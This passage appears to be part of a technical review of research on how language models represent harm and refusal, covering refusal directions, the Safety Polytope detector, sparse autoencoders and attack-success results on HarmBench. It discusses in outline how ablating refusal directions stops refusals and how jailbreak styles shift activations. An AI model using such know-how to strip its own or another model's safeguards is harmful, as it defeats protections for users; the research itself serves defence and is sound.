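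The comparison can't support that conclusion, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that separate the classes. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by exactly 1 on one coordinate and vary by 10 on two others for unrelated reasons. A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps the two irrelevant coordinates and drops the useful one, so the classes overlap even though a hyperplane separates them perfectly in the full space. UMAP might show two clean clusters in the same data because it pulls neighbours together. The separation score doesn't resolve this, because it compares distances within and between clusters and doesn't test the shape of the boundary.

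Hildebrandt and colleagues also saw several sub-clusters among the harmful prompts in Qwen2 1.5B. These may well reflect different kinds of harm, and the plots suggest that harm is represented in several dimensions. But any number of clusters can lie on the same side of a flat boundary. The researchers did not compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one on held-out activations, so they left curvature untested.

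A direct test of curvature would examine tangent directions, the directions in which activations move when the input changes slightly. On a curved surface, the line or plane that these directions span turns from place to place, as it does around a circle, while on a flat surface it stays the same. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) develops such a test. In small, fully understood networks, the test distinguished a curved task, modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), from a linear one, reconstructing vectors. None of the refusal studies above included a test of this kind.

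### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as those that lack necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as if it had a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including these and several safety categories. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

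Yet steering the activations along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which the unmodified models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused after steering along three of the directions.

| Steering direction | Gemma 2 9B, harmful | Gemma 2 9B, harmless | Llama 3 8B, harmful | Llama 3 8B, harmless |
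|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 | 97 | 88 | 85 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 94 | 65 | 70 |

No direction made the models refuse harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because steering along any two directions looks alike once the model refuses nearly everything, but they report a similar trade-off with weaker steering. The directions did change the wording of the refusals. Steering along the "human" direction produced reminders that the model isn't a person, and steering along the "incomplete" direction produced short expressions of confusion.

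A simple linear model reproduces this combination. Suppose each of the eleven directions is the sum of a shared core vector c and its own extra vector, where c and the extra vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then 0.5, close to what the researchers measured. Each direction is 45 degrees from c, so steering by the same amount along any of them moves the activations equally far along c. The average of all eleven is only 17 degrees from c, because averaging shrinks the extra part but leaves c unchanged.

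Under the same model, removing one category's direction should take away half of an activation's core component, while removing the average should take away 92%. The experiments roughly fit this prediction. In Gemma, removing a single category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals in a pooled set of harmful prompts, compared with 81% for a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories. The results for the other two language models fit less well, with one category's direction stopping 74% of refusals in Qwen. The paper also reports that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma's pooled test, where removing the same direction stopped 1.8% of refusals.

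Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features and found further evidence that different kinds of refusal have a common core. A small set of features was active in all kinds of refusal, while a larger set was specific to one or a few kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers. Averaging the directions of ten refusal features was enough to produce a single direction that controlled refusal in the same way. The structure is linear but has several dimensions, which explains how Arditi and colleagues could control refusal with one direction even though refusals differ.

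### Recognizing harm and refusing it

The models in these experiments refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one help distinguish these possibilities. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines where the activations from such cases fall relative to the two groups.

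Activations seem to track harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and the coming refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model would go on to answer were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the second, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answers. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

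Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence, because steering towards refusal favours the word "No" whether or not the model's judgment of harm has changed.

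The test has since had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. The initial figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 23%, but when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with a random direction of the same length as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies.

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two nearly align around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B but are almost perpendicular by layer 27. They measured harmfulness and refusal in both the prompt and the answer, which gives four directions, and report the same structure in five model families. For the two prompt directions, they used the same harmful and harmless prompts and changed only the token where they read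 the activations, so part of the angle may reflect token position. Llorente-Saguer's harm direction similarly changed with the method of pooling tokens.

Jailbreaks give clearer evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate quantities. Chua and colleagues found that prompts casting the model as an unrestricted character scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, while automatically reworded prompts scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal. Representing both patterns requires more than one direction, but two perpendicular directions are enough, so these results don't require a curved representation.

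*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The cosine similarity between them was at most about 0.1 at every layer. Harm was most visible at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing in length, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

Comparing directions at a single layer can also exaggerate how many there are. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that at layer 30, the refusal direction for Bashkir was nearly perpendicular to the one for English, with a cosine of −0.01, while the direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one. But the Bashkir refusal signal peaked around layers 35 to 40, so layer 30 was a poor place to measure it.

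Refusal also seems to depend on different information in different models, a narrow harm signal in OLMo 3 7B and much broader moral content in Llama 3.1 8B. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgments and swapped their activations along 1 to 16 directions related to morality. In OLMo, the swap's effect on moral judgment grew from 5% to 66% of the effect of a full swap. Its effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions, at about a quarter of the full swap's effect, which is roughly what a single harm direction achieved. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the gap between refusal and judgment includes zero. In Llama, the two effects were almost equal, at 85% for refusal and 79% for judgment.

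Studies disagree about whether harmfulness or refusal is more uniform. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories and that refusal directions vary less. In contrast, Shah and colleagues found nearly identical harm directions, and Joad and colleagues found distinct refusal directions. Differences in data could explain why both results conflict with Zhao and colleagues' findings, since Shah and colleagues compared every category with the same few Alpaca prompts, and Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to safety.

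### Grammar instead of danger?

A writer on an AI safety forum argues that the refusal direction tracks the grammatical form of a text rather than danger. The writer compared commands with statements and harmful topics with harmless ones, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a candle. In nine models, the score along a refusal direction depended far more on whether the text was a command than on whether the topic was dangerous, and texts about candles often scored higher than texts about bombs.

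The result is a useful warning, but it concerns a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found. The forum author's direction came from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course". Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so a difference between commands and statements is unlikely to explain their direction.

The author also built a second direction from pairs of commands that differed only in topic, and register still dominated its scores. This could happen even if harm were perfectly linear, as in the earlier example of harm and text length. If a coordinate mixes harm with a much larger amount of register, a direction built from pairs with the same register will still respond to register. A probe can learn to subtract register only from examples in which it varies. The author suggests that harm might instead be stored nonlinearly. Testing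 this would require comparing linear and nonlinear probes on texts that vary in both topic and register.

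## What does a concept encoder add to a set of linear tests?

If different kinds of harm lie along different directions, a detector can give each direction its own linear test and threshold. Chen and colleagues' Safety Polytope (SaP) method learns a set of such tests on the features from its concept encoder and flags any text that fails at least one.

### Where the polytope comes from

SaP starts from reinforcement learning, which often describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds costs for events such as driving too close to another car, and sets a limit on each cost. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a cost could measure how much harm each new token adds.

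Two of SaP's three authors had already worked on such problems in grid worlds and a driving simulation. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assumed that every cost is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The expected total cost of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is then a weighted sum too, and each limit has the form

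φⱼ · f(π) ≤ ξⱼ

where f(π) is the expected total of the features when the agent follows π, with later steps counting for less, φⱼ contains the weights for cost j, and ξⱼ is the limit. Each limit defines a half-space, so the policies that respect all of them form a polytope.

Every polytope is convex, which here means that safe policies can be mixed. If two policies both respect every limit, an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them has costs halfway between theirs, which are also within the limits. Lindner and colleagues used this to guarantee safety without knowing the costs. Any mixture of policies known to be safe is also safe, and they proved that the same demonstrations can't guarantee the safety of any larger set.

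SaP uses the same kind of region for single activations, but the proof doesn't apply to them. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the limit on average cost is 0.1. A model that gives one harmful answer in twenty has an average cost of 0.05, so its policy counts as safe, but a detector should still flag the harmful answer. Single activations also have no equivalent of the coin toss, because the point halfway between two safe activations may not be the activation of any text.

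The assumption of linear costs is also stronger for language models than for small grid worlds. In a process with finitely many states and actions, each state-action pair can have its own feature, which makes any cost linear. But Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens, and a few thousand features have to represent them all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory rests on assumptions that are hard to verify. I would treat the theory as a reason to try polytopes and judge them by the experiments.

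### From an activation to a set of facets

SaP trains on texts labeled safe or unsafe. It records the activation h of each text's last token at one layer, then trains the encoder and the tests that follow it without changing the language model's weights.

The encoder is one linear layer followed by a ReLU:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

Each entry of z is one feature, with its own row of weights in W and its own constant in c. A sparsity penalty on the size of the features pushes most of them to zero for any given text, in the hope that each remaining feature represents something narrow enough to name. SaP's encoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder's, doesn't have to preserve enough information to rebuild h.

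The tests are called facets. Facet k has a weight vector φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, both learned, and a text passes it if

φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ

A text counts as safe only if it passes all K facets.

Lindner and colleagues needed only safe demonstrations because they treated the smallest convex region containing those demonstrations as safe. In the thousands of dimensions of a language model's activations, a new safe text almost never falls inside the convex region spanned by a few thousand earlier ones, so this detector would flag nearly everything. SaP avoids this problem by learning its facets from both safe and unsafe examples.

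### What the loss rewards

A safe text has to pass every facet, while an unsafe text has to fail only one, so the loss treats them differently. In simplified form, with m as a safety margin, the penalties are:

safe text: the sum over all k of max(0, φₖ · z − ξₖ + m)

unsafe text: max(0, m − (φₐ · z − ξₐ)), where a is the facet assigned to that text

The penalty is zero for a safe text that is inside every facet by at least m, and for an unsafe text that is past its assigned facet by at least m, regardless of its position relative to the other facets.

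The labels mark unsafe texts only as "unsafe", so the method needs another way to assign each one to a facet. Assigning each text to the facet on which it already scores highest can put nearly all of them in one facet, because a facet that happens to do well early in training receives more texts and improves further. SaP counters this with an entropy term that favours spreading the unsafe texts across facets. Chen and colleagues list this heuristic assignment among their method's limitations.

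Existing theory on learning polytopes covers an easier problem than SaP's. *Learning convex polytopes with margin* (Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in t and fits all the training data with about t log t half-spaces, where t is the number of half-spaces in the best possible polytope. The result requires that some polytope separate the two classes perfectly, with a margin. Labelled texts may not meet that requirement, and during training SaP's encoder also moves the points that the facets must separate.

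### Two facets, one safe text and one unsafe text

In a simple example, activations have two coordinates, x and y, and the encoder has two features. Facet 1 tests the first feature alone, and facet 2 tests the sum of the two features.

| | Safe text | Unsafe text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation (x, y) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| z₁ = ReLU(x − y) | 1 | 0 |
| z₂ = ReLU(x + y − 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Facet 1: z₁ ≤ 2 | 1, pass | 0, pass |
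| Facet 2: z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4 | 2, pass | 5, fail |

The unsafe text passes facet 1 comfortably, but failing facet 2 is enough to flag it.

With a margin of 1, the loss for both texts is zero if the unsafe one is assigned to facet 2. If it were assigned to facet 1, its penalty would be 1 − (0 − 2) = 3. Training would then lower facet 1's threshold and give that facet some weight on z₂, making it more like facet 2. What each facet learns to detect therefore depends on both the assignment and the data.

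### Moving an activation back inside

For steering, SaP looks for the nearest activation that passes every facet. At (2, 5), only z₂ is active, and facet 2 requires x + y to be at most 6. The nearest such point is (1.5, 4.5).

An activation at (3, 0) has features (3, 1), so it fails facet 1 and barely passes facet 2. Its nearest safe point is (2.5, 0.5). The two corrections are equally long but perpendicular, since one lowers both coordinates and the other lowers x while raising y. Activation addition can't make both corrections because it pushes every activation the same way. SaP also leaves an activation unchanged if it already passes every facet.

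In a real model, SaP searches for the new point by gradient descent, which is slow. Tran and colleagues measured about 190 milliseconds for each corrected token on Qwen2 1.5B, with 100 steps per token. A point inside the polytope also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, because the search keeps the correction small but doesn't check that the new activation resembles one the model would produce for a real text.

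### Is SaP linear?

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Tran and colleagues still call SaP "limited to linear classifiers". That holds only for the encoder's features. As a function of the activation, a facet's score is

φₖ · ReLU(Wh + c) − ξₖ

which is a neural network with one hidden layer. It is piecewise linear, meaning that it is linear within each region where the same features are active and can change slope at the border between regions.

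Facet 2 in the example is one flat test on the features, but its boundary in activation space bends at two corners, forming three flat pieces. The boundary follows the line x + y = 6 down to the point (3, 3), runs straight down along x = 3 to (3, −1), and then follows x − y = 4.

How far the boundary can bend depends on the signs of the facet's weights.

### Non-negative weights keep the safe region convex

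A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Each encoder feature is a convex function of h, even if the encoder's own weights are negative, because a ReLU is flat and then rises. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and the points where a convex function stays at or below a threshold form a convex set. The region remains convex when a text must pass several such facets.

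Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that the output of a network of any depth is convex in the input if every weight after the first layer is non-negative and every activation function is convex and non-decreasing, as with a ReLU.

In this case the encoder gives SaP more flat tests without changing the kind of region it can represent. A sum of ReLUs is at most 4 exactly when *every* selection of the quantities inside them adds up to at most 4, because the ReLUs themselves pick out the selection with the largest total. For facet 2, the selections give three tests:

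x − y ≤ 4

x + y − 2 ≤ 4

(x − y) + (x + y − 2) ≤ 4, or x ≤ 3

These are the three pieces of its boundary. With ten positive weights, one facet can replace up to 1,023 linear tests on the activation. But it still can't exclude an unsafe point while keeping the safe points that surround it, and neither can a polytope drawn directly in activation space.

### Negative weights can cut a hole in it

Let the activation be a single number h, with features ReLU(h) and ReLU(h − 1). One facet weights them by 1 and −2, with a threshold of 0.5.

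| h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(h − 1) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | safe |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | safe, on the boundary |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | unsafe |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | safe, on the boundary |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | safe |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | safe |

The score rises until h reaches 1 and then falls, so only the interval between 0.5 and 1.5 is unsafe. The safe region therefore has two parts and isn't convex, even though SaP used a single linear facet. This is possible because the encoder bends the number line into a path with a corner at (1, 0), and the facet is a straight line in the encoder's output space that cuts off that corner.

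The same facet, with h replaced by x + y, solves the owner-and-stranger problem, which no linear probe on x and y could solve. The two safe cases have sums of 0 and 2, and both unsafe cases have a sum of 1.

One facet can also separate the earlier unsafe island at (0, 0) from the four safe points around it, each 2 units away along an axis. If the features are ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), they add up to |x| + |y|. With all four weights and the threshold set to −1, a text passes only when |x| + |y| is at least 1. The unsafe region is then a diamond around the origin, and all four safe points lie outside it.

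The general reason is that any ReLU network can be written as one convex piecewise-linear function minus another (*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, 2023). Positive facet weights contribute to the first function and negative ones to the second. Subtracting the second function can make the safe region non-convex, but it doesn't always. With weights 1 and −1 in the example above, the score rises to 1 and stays there, so everything above 0.5 is unsafe and the safe region is still convex.

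Neither SaP's definition nor its loss requires non-negative weights, so a trained polytope may or may not be convex in activation space. Inspecting the signs of its weights would be an easy first check.

| Method | Boundary in activation space | Safe region in activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one hyperplane | a half-space |
| Several facets, no encoder | flat pieces, one per facet | convex |
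| Encoder, non-negative facet weights | flat pieces, often many per facet | convex |
| Encoder, facet weights of any sign | flat pieces, often many per facet | may have holes or separate parts |

With enough features, a weighted sum of ReLUs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. So SaP's facets don't confine it to simple safe regions, though Tran and colleagues imply that they do. Their own method replaces each facet with a five-layer neural network, with the parameter count matched to SaP's, so they are comparing a shallow nonlinear classifier with a deeper one.

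This flexibility has drawbacks. An encoder with 16,384 features on activations of 4,096 numbers would have about 67 million weights, while a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, so a perfect training score proves even less for SaP than for a probe. Steering also becomes less predictable when the safe region isn't convex. In the one-number example, gradient descent moves an activation of 0.9 down to 0.5 and an activation of 1.1 up to 1.5, so two nearly identical texts would receive opposite corrections.

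### Attack success with and without SaP

Chen and colleagues attacked three chat models with adversarial prompts from HarmBench and compared the attack success rate with and without SaP's steering.

| Model | ASR without SaP | ASR with SaP | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 98% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 57% |

Few attacks still worked on the two larger models, while about one in eight did on Qwen2. Chen and colleagues report that the models kept their performance on standard tasks, so SaP didn't reduce successful attacks simply by breaking the models.

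Results on standard tasks don't rule out damage to the steered answers, because these tasks consist of harmless questions, on which a good polytope should rarely intervene. In the experiments, steering sometimes made Ministral's outputs incoherent, so some of the large drop in its attack success rate may come from incoherent text. Counting coherent refusals separately from incoherent outputs would show how much.

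The size of the effect also seems to depend on the setup, since SaP left Ministral's ASR at 23.9% when Tran and colleagues reran it. The three models are small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and old, having come out in 2023 and 2024. Current models are much larger and often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives a method that intervenes token by token many more chances to disrupt the text. We can't tell from these results how well SaP would work on current models.

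### Removing the encoder

The most direct evidence about the encoder comes from an ablation in which Chen and colleagues applied the facets directly to the activations. On Ministral, the attack success rate was 1.7% with the encoder and 51.5% without it, only slightly below the unprotected model's rate. On Qwen2, the encoder made little difference.

Ministral's safe region may need a bent boundary, but removing the encoder also removes many trainable weights and the sparsity penalty, which could explain the result instead. Testing an encoder of the same size with no ReLU would help to separate these explanations. A linear function of a linear function is still linear, so that encoder couldn't bend any boundary, and any improvement would have to come from easier training or the different penalty.

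ASR also combines the effects of detection and steering. The plain facets may have failed to detect most of the harmful activations, or they may have detected them but moved them in directions that had no effect on the rest of the model. Only the first would mean that the boundary had the wrong shape. Comparing how accurately the two versions classify held-out texts would show which happened.

The encoder helped on Ministral but not on Qwen2, even though SaP left more room for improvement on Qwen2 than on the other models. This suggests that flat boundaries are not the main obstacle in every model.

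### How many facets does it take?

Chen and colleagues varied the number of facets on BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. Classification accuracy improved as they added facets and levelled off at around 30 to 40. For steering, the attack success rate stabilized at around 20 to 30 facets.

Given enough features, a single facet could in principle represent almost any boundary. The gains from extra facets therefore show what makes a good boundary easier to find with an encoder of a given size, not that the safe region has 30 or 40 sides. The paper also reports inactive facets, which no text violates, so the nominal number overstates how many affect the boundary.

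Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found more redundancy when they trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category on Qwen2 1.5B. For some categories, including discrimination and violence, the number of facets that an unsafe text violated grew in proportion to the total number of facets, while accuracy stayed flat. The additional facets mostly caught texts that other facets already caught. SaP's loss doesn't discourage this, because it requires an unsafe text to violate its assigned facet and places no constraint on the others.

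With random starting weights, the number of facets that gave the best accuracy ranged from 5 to 25 depending on the category. Much of that range could be noise, since several numbers scored almost equally well and chance could decide which came first. Accuracy depended far more on the category than on the number of facets. The best accuracy was 95.9% for animal abuse and 70.9% for misinformation, and adding facets did not close that gap. When Uehara and colleagues replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, two facets were usually enough.

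The two sets of results are compatible. Separate facets are more useful in a joint polytope, which has to cover 14 kinds of harm, than in one that covers a single kind.

### Do the facets correspond to kinds of harm?

The only labels used to train SaP are "safe" and "unsafe". When Chen and colleagues later compared the facets with BeaverTails' categories, they found that different facets responded to different kinds of harm. For example, one facet responded when a user asked for fabricated content.

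A linear probe reports one score, while a violated facet can indicate what is wrong with a text, and SaP's correction depends on which facet is violated. A reviewer could also loosen the threshold of a facet that produces too many false alarms without changing the others, although keeping the facets balanced might require retraining.

However, the method itself should produce some specialization. The entropy term spreads unsafe texts across facets, and texts about the same subject have similar activations, so they will tend to land on the same facet. Clustering the unsafe activations without any facets might match the categories about as well, so the facets need to beat that baseline. A facet could also be tracking a subject, such as drugs, more than the harm. BeaverTails reduces this risk somewhat because it labels pairs of questions and answers, so a dangerous question can appear with a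 safe answer. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would test more strictly whether a "drugs" facet separates requests for dosage advice from requests for a recipe.

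## Do sparse autoencoders make safety boundaries simpler?

SaP's encoder learns its features only from the safety labels and a sparsity penalty. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has to rebuild the whole activation from its features, and many researchers hoped that this would make the features match the concepts a model uses. A safety boundary drawn in such features might then need fewer facets and work better on new texts. Uehara and colleagues found that two facets are usually enough for one kind of harm when the boundary uses SAE features. This seems to support the hope for fewer facets, but their own numbers suggest that the SAE contributes little to the result. On new data, linear probes on raw activations have usually done better than probes on SAE features.

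### Training by reconstruction

An SAE's encoder can have the same form as SaP's, z = ReLU(Wh + c). A second linear layer, the decoder, turns the features back into an estimate ĥ of the activation. It does this by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training minimizes

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. This needs no labels.

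An SAE still loses some information. Suppose a concept is present at strength a, along a direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. If the SAE gives it the feature value z, the concept adds (a − z)² + λz to the loss. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 3 gets a feature value of 2.5, and one of strength 0.4 gets a value of zero. A linear probe on the raw activation could still detect the weak concept by giving it a large weight.

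Using an SAE as a safety encoder assumes that its learned features include the harmful concept, or a few concepts that add up to it, and that whatever the reconstruction leaves out doesn't matter for safety. Either assumption can fail because the training objective favors features that explain a lot of the activation, and those may concern topic or grammar more than harm.

### Two facets per kind of harm

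Uehara and colleagues first trained a 16,384-feature SAE without the safety labels. For each of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories, they then grouped the unsafe texts into clusters in the SAE's feature space and created one facet per cluster, initially pointing towards the cluster's centre. Finally, they trained the facets and the SAE together on a loss that combined SaP's penalties with the reconstruction and sparsity terms.

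On Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure selected two facets for 12 of the 14 categories and three for another. The paper has no result for the remaining category, sexual content. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs and weapons, and was at least 96% in ten categories. On the base version of the model, two facets were again best for 12 categories, but accuracy was as low as 80.6%.

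The contrast is with the 5 to 25 randomly started facets that did best on the smaller Qwen2 1.5B. With the SAE, the number for that model was between 2 and 5, and it was 2 in ten categories. These are some of the results:

| Category | Facets, random start | Accuracy | Facets, SAE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 5 | 93.1% | 2 | 83.3% |
| Unethical but non-violent behaviour | 20 | 83.7% | 2 | 80.3% |
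| Animal abuse | 6 | 95.9% | 2 | 93.6% |
| Drugs and weapons | 10 | 94.0% | 5 | 94.0% |
| Terrorism | 6 | 89.5% | 2 | 90.5% |
| Controversial topics and politics | 14 | 80.2% | 3 | 82.3% |

Accuracy fell in nine of the 14 categories and rose in four. For child abuse, the error rate more than doubled, from 6.9% to 16.7%, while the number of facets fell by only three.

All these tests used held-out English texts from BeaverTails, without jailbreaks, so the accuracies don't measure how well the method would work on prompts from a new source.

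### Would two facets have been enough anyway?

Uehara and colleagues chose the number of facets in two ways. For random starts, they tried between 2 and 25 facets and kept the number that gave the highest accuracy. For the SAE, they kept the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. That score needs at least two clusters, so the procedure couldn't have chosen a single facet even if one would have been enough.

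The paper also compares layers using two randomly started facets per category. On the final layer of Qwen2 1.5B, these averaged 89.0%, while the best random-start results from the search over facet numbers averaged 88.4%. On the Qwen3.5-9B layer used for the SAE results, two randomly started facets averaged 97.2%, compared with 97.0% for the SAE's facets. Two facets may therefore be enough for a single category without any special starting point.

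The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful. Uehara and colleagues compare their two facets with the 20 to 30 that SaP needs, but their two cover one category and SaP's cover all 14. At two per category, they would need 28 facets, and the joint model they trained had 36. The encoder also does most of the arithmetic, because it has to compute 16,384 features before any facet can be applied.

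### Cones instead of flat facets

Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing each facet with a cone. A cone has a tip a, an axis φ of length 1 that passes through the tip, and an angle α. A text is unsafe if its features z lie inside the cone, which means that

(z − a) · φ − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0

At 90 degrees, cos α is zero, the second term vanishes, and the cone becomes an ordinary half-space.

A cone with its tip at (2, 0) and its axis along (1, 0) might flag any point within 45 degrees of the axis, measured from the tip. It would flag (4, 1), which is about 27 degrees off the axis, but not (3, 3), which is about 72 degrees off. The flat test x > 2 would flag both. The safe region outside a cone isn't convex. In this example, (4, 3) and (4, −3) are both safe, but (4, 0), halfway between them, is unsafe.

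Cones were hard to train. Without a careful schedule for adjusting the axis and angle, the angle tended to widen to 90 degrees, and accuracy on the drugs category fell to 53.5% in the worst case. Flat facets reached over 98% on the same category, so the low accuracy must have come from a badly aimed axis, not from the flatness of a 90-degree cone. Training the axis first, then the angle, then both together kept accuracy at 93% or above in every category, though most cones still ended up between 70 and 90 degrees.

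Cones did better in 12 of 13 categories when they started from the SAE's clusters rather than from clusters found in the raw activations. The average gain for cones was about one percentage point, and the benefit for polytopes was not statistically significant. Uehara and colleagues conclude that cones started from the SAE's clusters fit the unsafe clusters better than flat facets do.

Their accuracy figures suggest a more modest conclusion, that a good starting direction brought cones level with polytopes but not ahead of them. With starting directions from the raw activations, cones were less accurate than polytopes in 10 of 13 categories. With starting directions from the SAE, they were more accurate in five categories, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two.

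Cones were more accurate than polytopes when one model covered all 14 categories, scoring 95.6% against 94.0% on 29,414 test samples. But the cone's definition rescales every axis to the same length, while the polytope's weights had very different lengths, and the researchers attribute the polytope's lower score to this difference. A third shape, the cylinder, helps separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of shape. Most of the cylinders' radii shrank to zero in training, which left flat tests with rescaled weights, and these reached 95.0%. Rescaling could therefore account for most of the cones' lead.

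### Is harm nearly linear?

Uehara and colleagues take the success of two facets as suggestive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis in the SAE's feature space. This is weak evidence even for that limited claim. The SAE's encoder contains a ReLU, like SaP's, and its second round of training used the safety labels, so it could have learned to transform the activations nonlinearly so that a flat boundary would work. A linear probe on the raw activations, with the same texts and labels, would test linearity more directly.

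*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) points out that a boundary can be flat in the space of concept strengths but not in activation space, even if the model stores every concept as a direction. Suppose a harmful concept has the direction (1, 1), two harmless concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one of the three is present at a time. The rule "the harmful concept is stronger than 0.5" is a flat boundary in the space of concept strengths. In activation space, harmless texts at strength 2 are at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a harmful text at strength 1 is at (1, 1), halfway between them, so no hyperplane can separate it from both.

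A single SAE feature with a ReLU can't pick out the harmful text either, because the feature is active on one side of a hyperplane. Several features together can. The sum

ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)

is 2 for the harmful text and 0 for both harmless ones. One facet on these three features would therefore solve the problem.

How often this happens in language models depends on how many concepts each activation stores. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a model stores a million concepts and uses 100 at a time, recovering them all takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. An activation with 4,096 numbers would be large enough for the nonlinear method but too small for the linear one. These estimates are only illustrative, because they leave out unknown constants and a probe for harm has to recover only one concept.

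In the simulations, an SAE also recovered the concepts poorly when it was trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on others. A slower method, which searches for the best few concepts separately for each activation, classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly when given the true directions. Running the same search with the SAE's directions barely helped, because many of those directions were wrong. When the slower method learned its own directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe as the number of concepts grew.

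On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the differences were small. Average accuracy across eight text-classification datasets was 95.8% for the search method, 95.6% for a linear probe on raw activations and 94.6% for a probe on SAE features. These tests used familiar data, for which the simulations suggest little difference.

### SAE features against raw activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks that ranged from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes on at most 1,024 examples per task, mostly with activations from Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baseline probes on raw activations used logistic regression (with and without first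 reducing the number of dimensions), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

They then tested whether adding SAE probes to these baselines would help a practitioner who always picked the method that did best on validation data. With enough balanced data, the average test result fell slightly. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, it didn't improve meaningfully. In a direct comparison with wrong labels in the training data, SAE probes also failed to beat logistic regression overall. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets.

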